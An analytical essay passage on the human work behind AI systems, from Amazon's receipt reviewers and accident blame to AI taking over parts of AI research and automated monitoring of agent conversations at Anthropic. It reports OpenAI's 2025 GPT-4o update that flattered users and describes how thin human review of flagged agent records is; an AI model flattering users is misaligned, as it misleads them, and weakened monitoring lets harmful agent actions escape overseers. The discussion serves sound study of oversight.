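The two accounts may be closer than they seem. If most of the 700 reviews produced training data, the software could have handled most receipts by itself even though people watched most visits. But if most of them corrected bills, the software was doing much less than customers thought. Amazon could settle this by publishing how many reviews served each purpose, so the uncertainty here comes from corporate secrecy rather than from neural networks.

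Labeling also doesn't end once a system works. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to the grocery stores' layouts and products would have required significant retraining. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores, although other businesses were by then using Just Walk Out in more than 360 locations.

### What people can explain without opening the network

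People can find out what Amazon's reviewers do without interpreting its neural networks. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll makes a more general version of this argument in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018). The people who build or operate a software system have a purpose for it, choose a design, make assumptions about where it will work, and decide when it is good enough to use. They can therefore say what the purpose was, why they chose the design and which tests satisfied them, even if they can't explain the weights. Outsiders can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people.

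Kroll concludes that policymakers shouldn't accept that some systems are necessarily inscrutable. An operator who can't say why a system was fit for its purpose has failed at an ordinary engineering duty.

A mistake at OpenAI shows how much a company's decisions can explain about a model's behavior. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an account of what had gone wrong. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

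The causes in this explanation are a choice of objective, a missing test and a decision to overrule the testers. OpenAI could change all of them next time, and nobody needed to trace the flattery through the model's neurons to find them. This explanation is also much more useful to a regulator than a list of activations would be.

Kroll goes too far in claiming that people can always explain a system's mechanisms, which isn't yet true of large language models. The appeal to purpose is also weaker for these models than for a credit score. A lender knows what its score is for, but a chatbot's developer can't list everything people will ask the chatbot to do, let alone test it all. The duty then falls partly on whoever puts the model to a particular use. OpenAI could give its explanation because it had the records, and outsiders know about the testers' doubts only because the company chose to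 mention them.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The people behind a system tend to go unnoticed while it works, but when it fails, one of them may get all the attention. Elish, the anthropologist who wrote with danah boyd about the magic of big data, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

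One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots' response made the plane stall. Many reports blamed pilot error. Elish points out that after years of flying with automation, pilots had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then had to do it without warning in an emergency.

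A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea less well. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off when its own system was driving, and it had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

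Vasquez was partly to blame. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the drive, and they named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. But they also criticized Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for failing to deal with people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually gets things right. Elish's idea is most useful here as a reminder to look at who designed the operator's job, since somebody at Uber had decided that one person, with almost nothing to do for hours, would be the last safeguard.

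With driverless cars, this person works from outside the car. Miller notes that Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate in early 2026 that some workers who help its cars in difficult situations are in the Philippines. Waymo says these workers advise the car but don't drive it. If a car follows bad advice and hurts someone, investigators will need to know what the worker could see and how long the worker had to respond.

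In a moral crumple zone, one junior employee takes all the blame, while talk of enchanted determinism makes it seem that nobody is to blame. In both cases, the people who chose the design and approved its use escape attention.

### Work that AI now does itself

People used to do all of the hidden work behind AI systems, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. Critics who insist that there are always humans behind the machine must account for this.

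Models have been rating answers for several years. In Anthropic's 2022 method, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. In the original study, people still rated answers for helpfulness, but a model rated them for harmlessness. Few people should regret this loss of human work, because fewer workers have to read descriptions of abuse.

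Models also generate training data. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, its reasoning model. R1 was itself trained on human writing, but that hardly shows that people are in charge, because someone who wrote a web page in 2009 made no decision about how a model would reason 16 years later.

The more serious challenge concerns the people who design and train the models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this work AI does. Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures.

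In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions and a person only supervises. This is the level just below full autonomy on Anthropic's scale, which starts at no AI involvement. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. More than 90 percent was at least collaborative, so Claude shared at least 64 percent of the work with people without leading it.

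To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Using Claude for this is a weak point, since a model might overrate the work of models like itself, or miss an important choice that a researcher made in a corridor conversation. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check such numbers.

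Some outside evidence supports this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes an 11-week investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The pace estimate is uncertain, because different ways of analyzing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't fully examine the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

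### Which decisions are still human

People have been quicker to give up decisions about how to do a task than decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude with each instruction.

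However, the boundary between planning and execution is shifting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. AI already does much of the engineering and may take over research too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. It reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. A research project consists largely of such choices, so the person who sets the goal may decide less and less of what follows.

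Checking has become harder as well. The Decoder reports that human review of code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic and mentions Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can speed up if one part doesn't. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human review. If AI makes the other 90 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours, and review is more than half of that. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring the total below 10 hours, so a company that wants to go faster has a strong reason to review less.

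Anthropic already leaves most of the monitoring of its AI agents to software. IT之家 reports that automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' conversations each week, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. People read about one flagged record in 2,000. They still decide what the software should flag and how many cases to read, but they know very little about most cases. If an agent causes harm and the warning ranked 51st, it would be unfair to blame the reviewer who read the first 50.

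A decision is better counted as human when a person understood the choice and could realistically have made a different one, not just when people chose to delegate it. Someone who spends an afternoon deciding what a model's training should reward meets this test, but someone who approves Claude's 40th proposal of the day after a ten-second glance does not, even if their name is on the approval. If delegation were enough, no amount of automation could count against the critics' argument, and we could learn nothing from it about how AI development has changed.

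By this standard, people now play a much smaller part in rating routine answers, writing code and choosing the next experiment. They still decide what to build, which rules a model should follow, how much to spend on computing power, when to release a model and where to use it. Far fewer people make these decisions than label data, and the decision-makers are easier to identify.

They also decide how much more to hand over. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities, and not cross each limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response in December, gave comparable data about the company's own models and discussed how such limits might work. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that developers must avoid letting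 AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.
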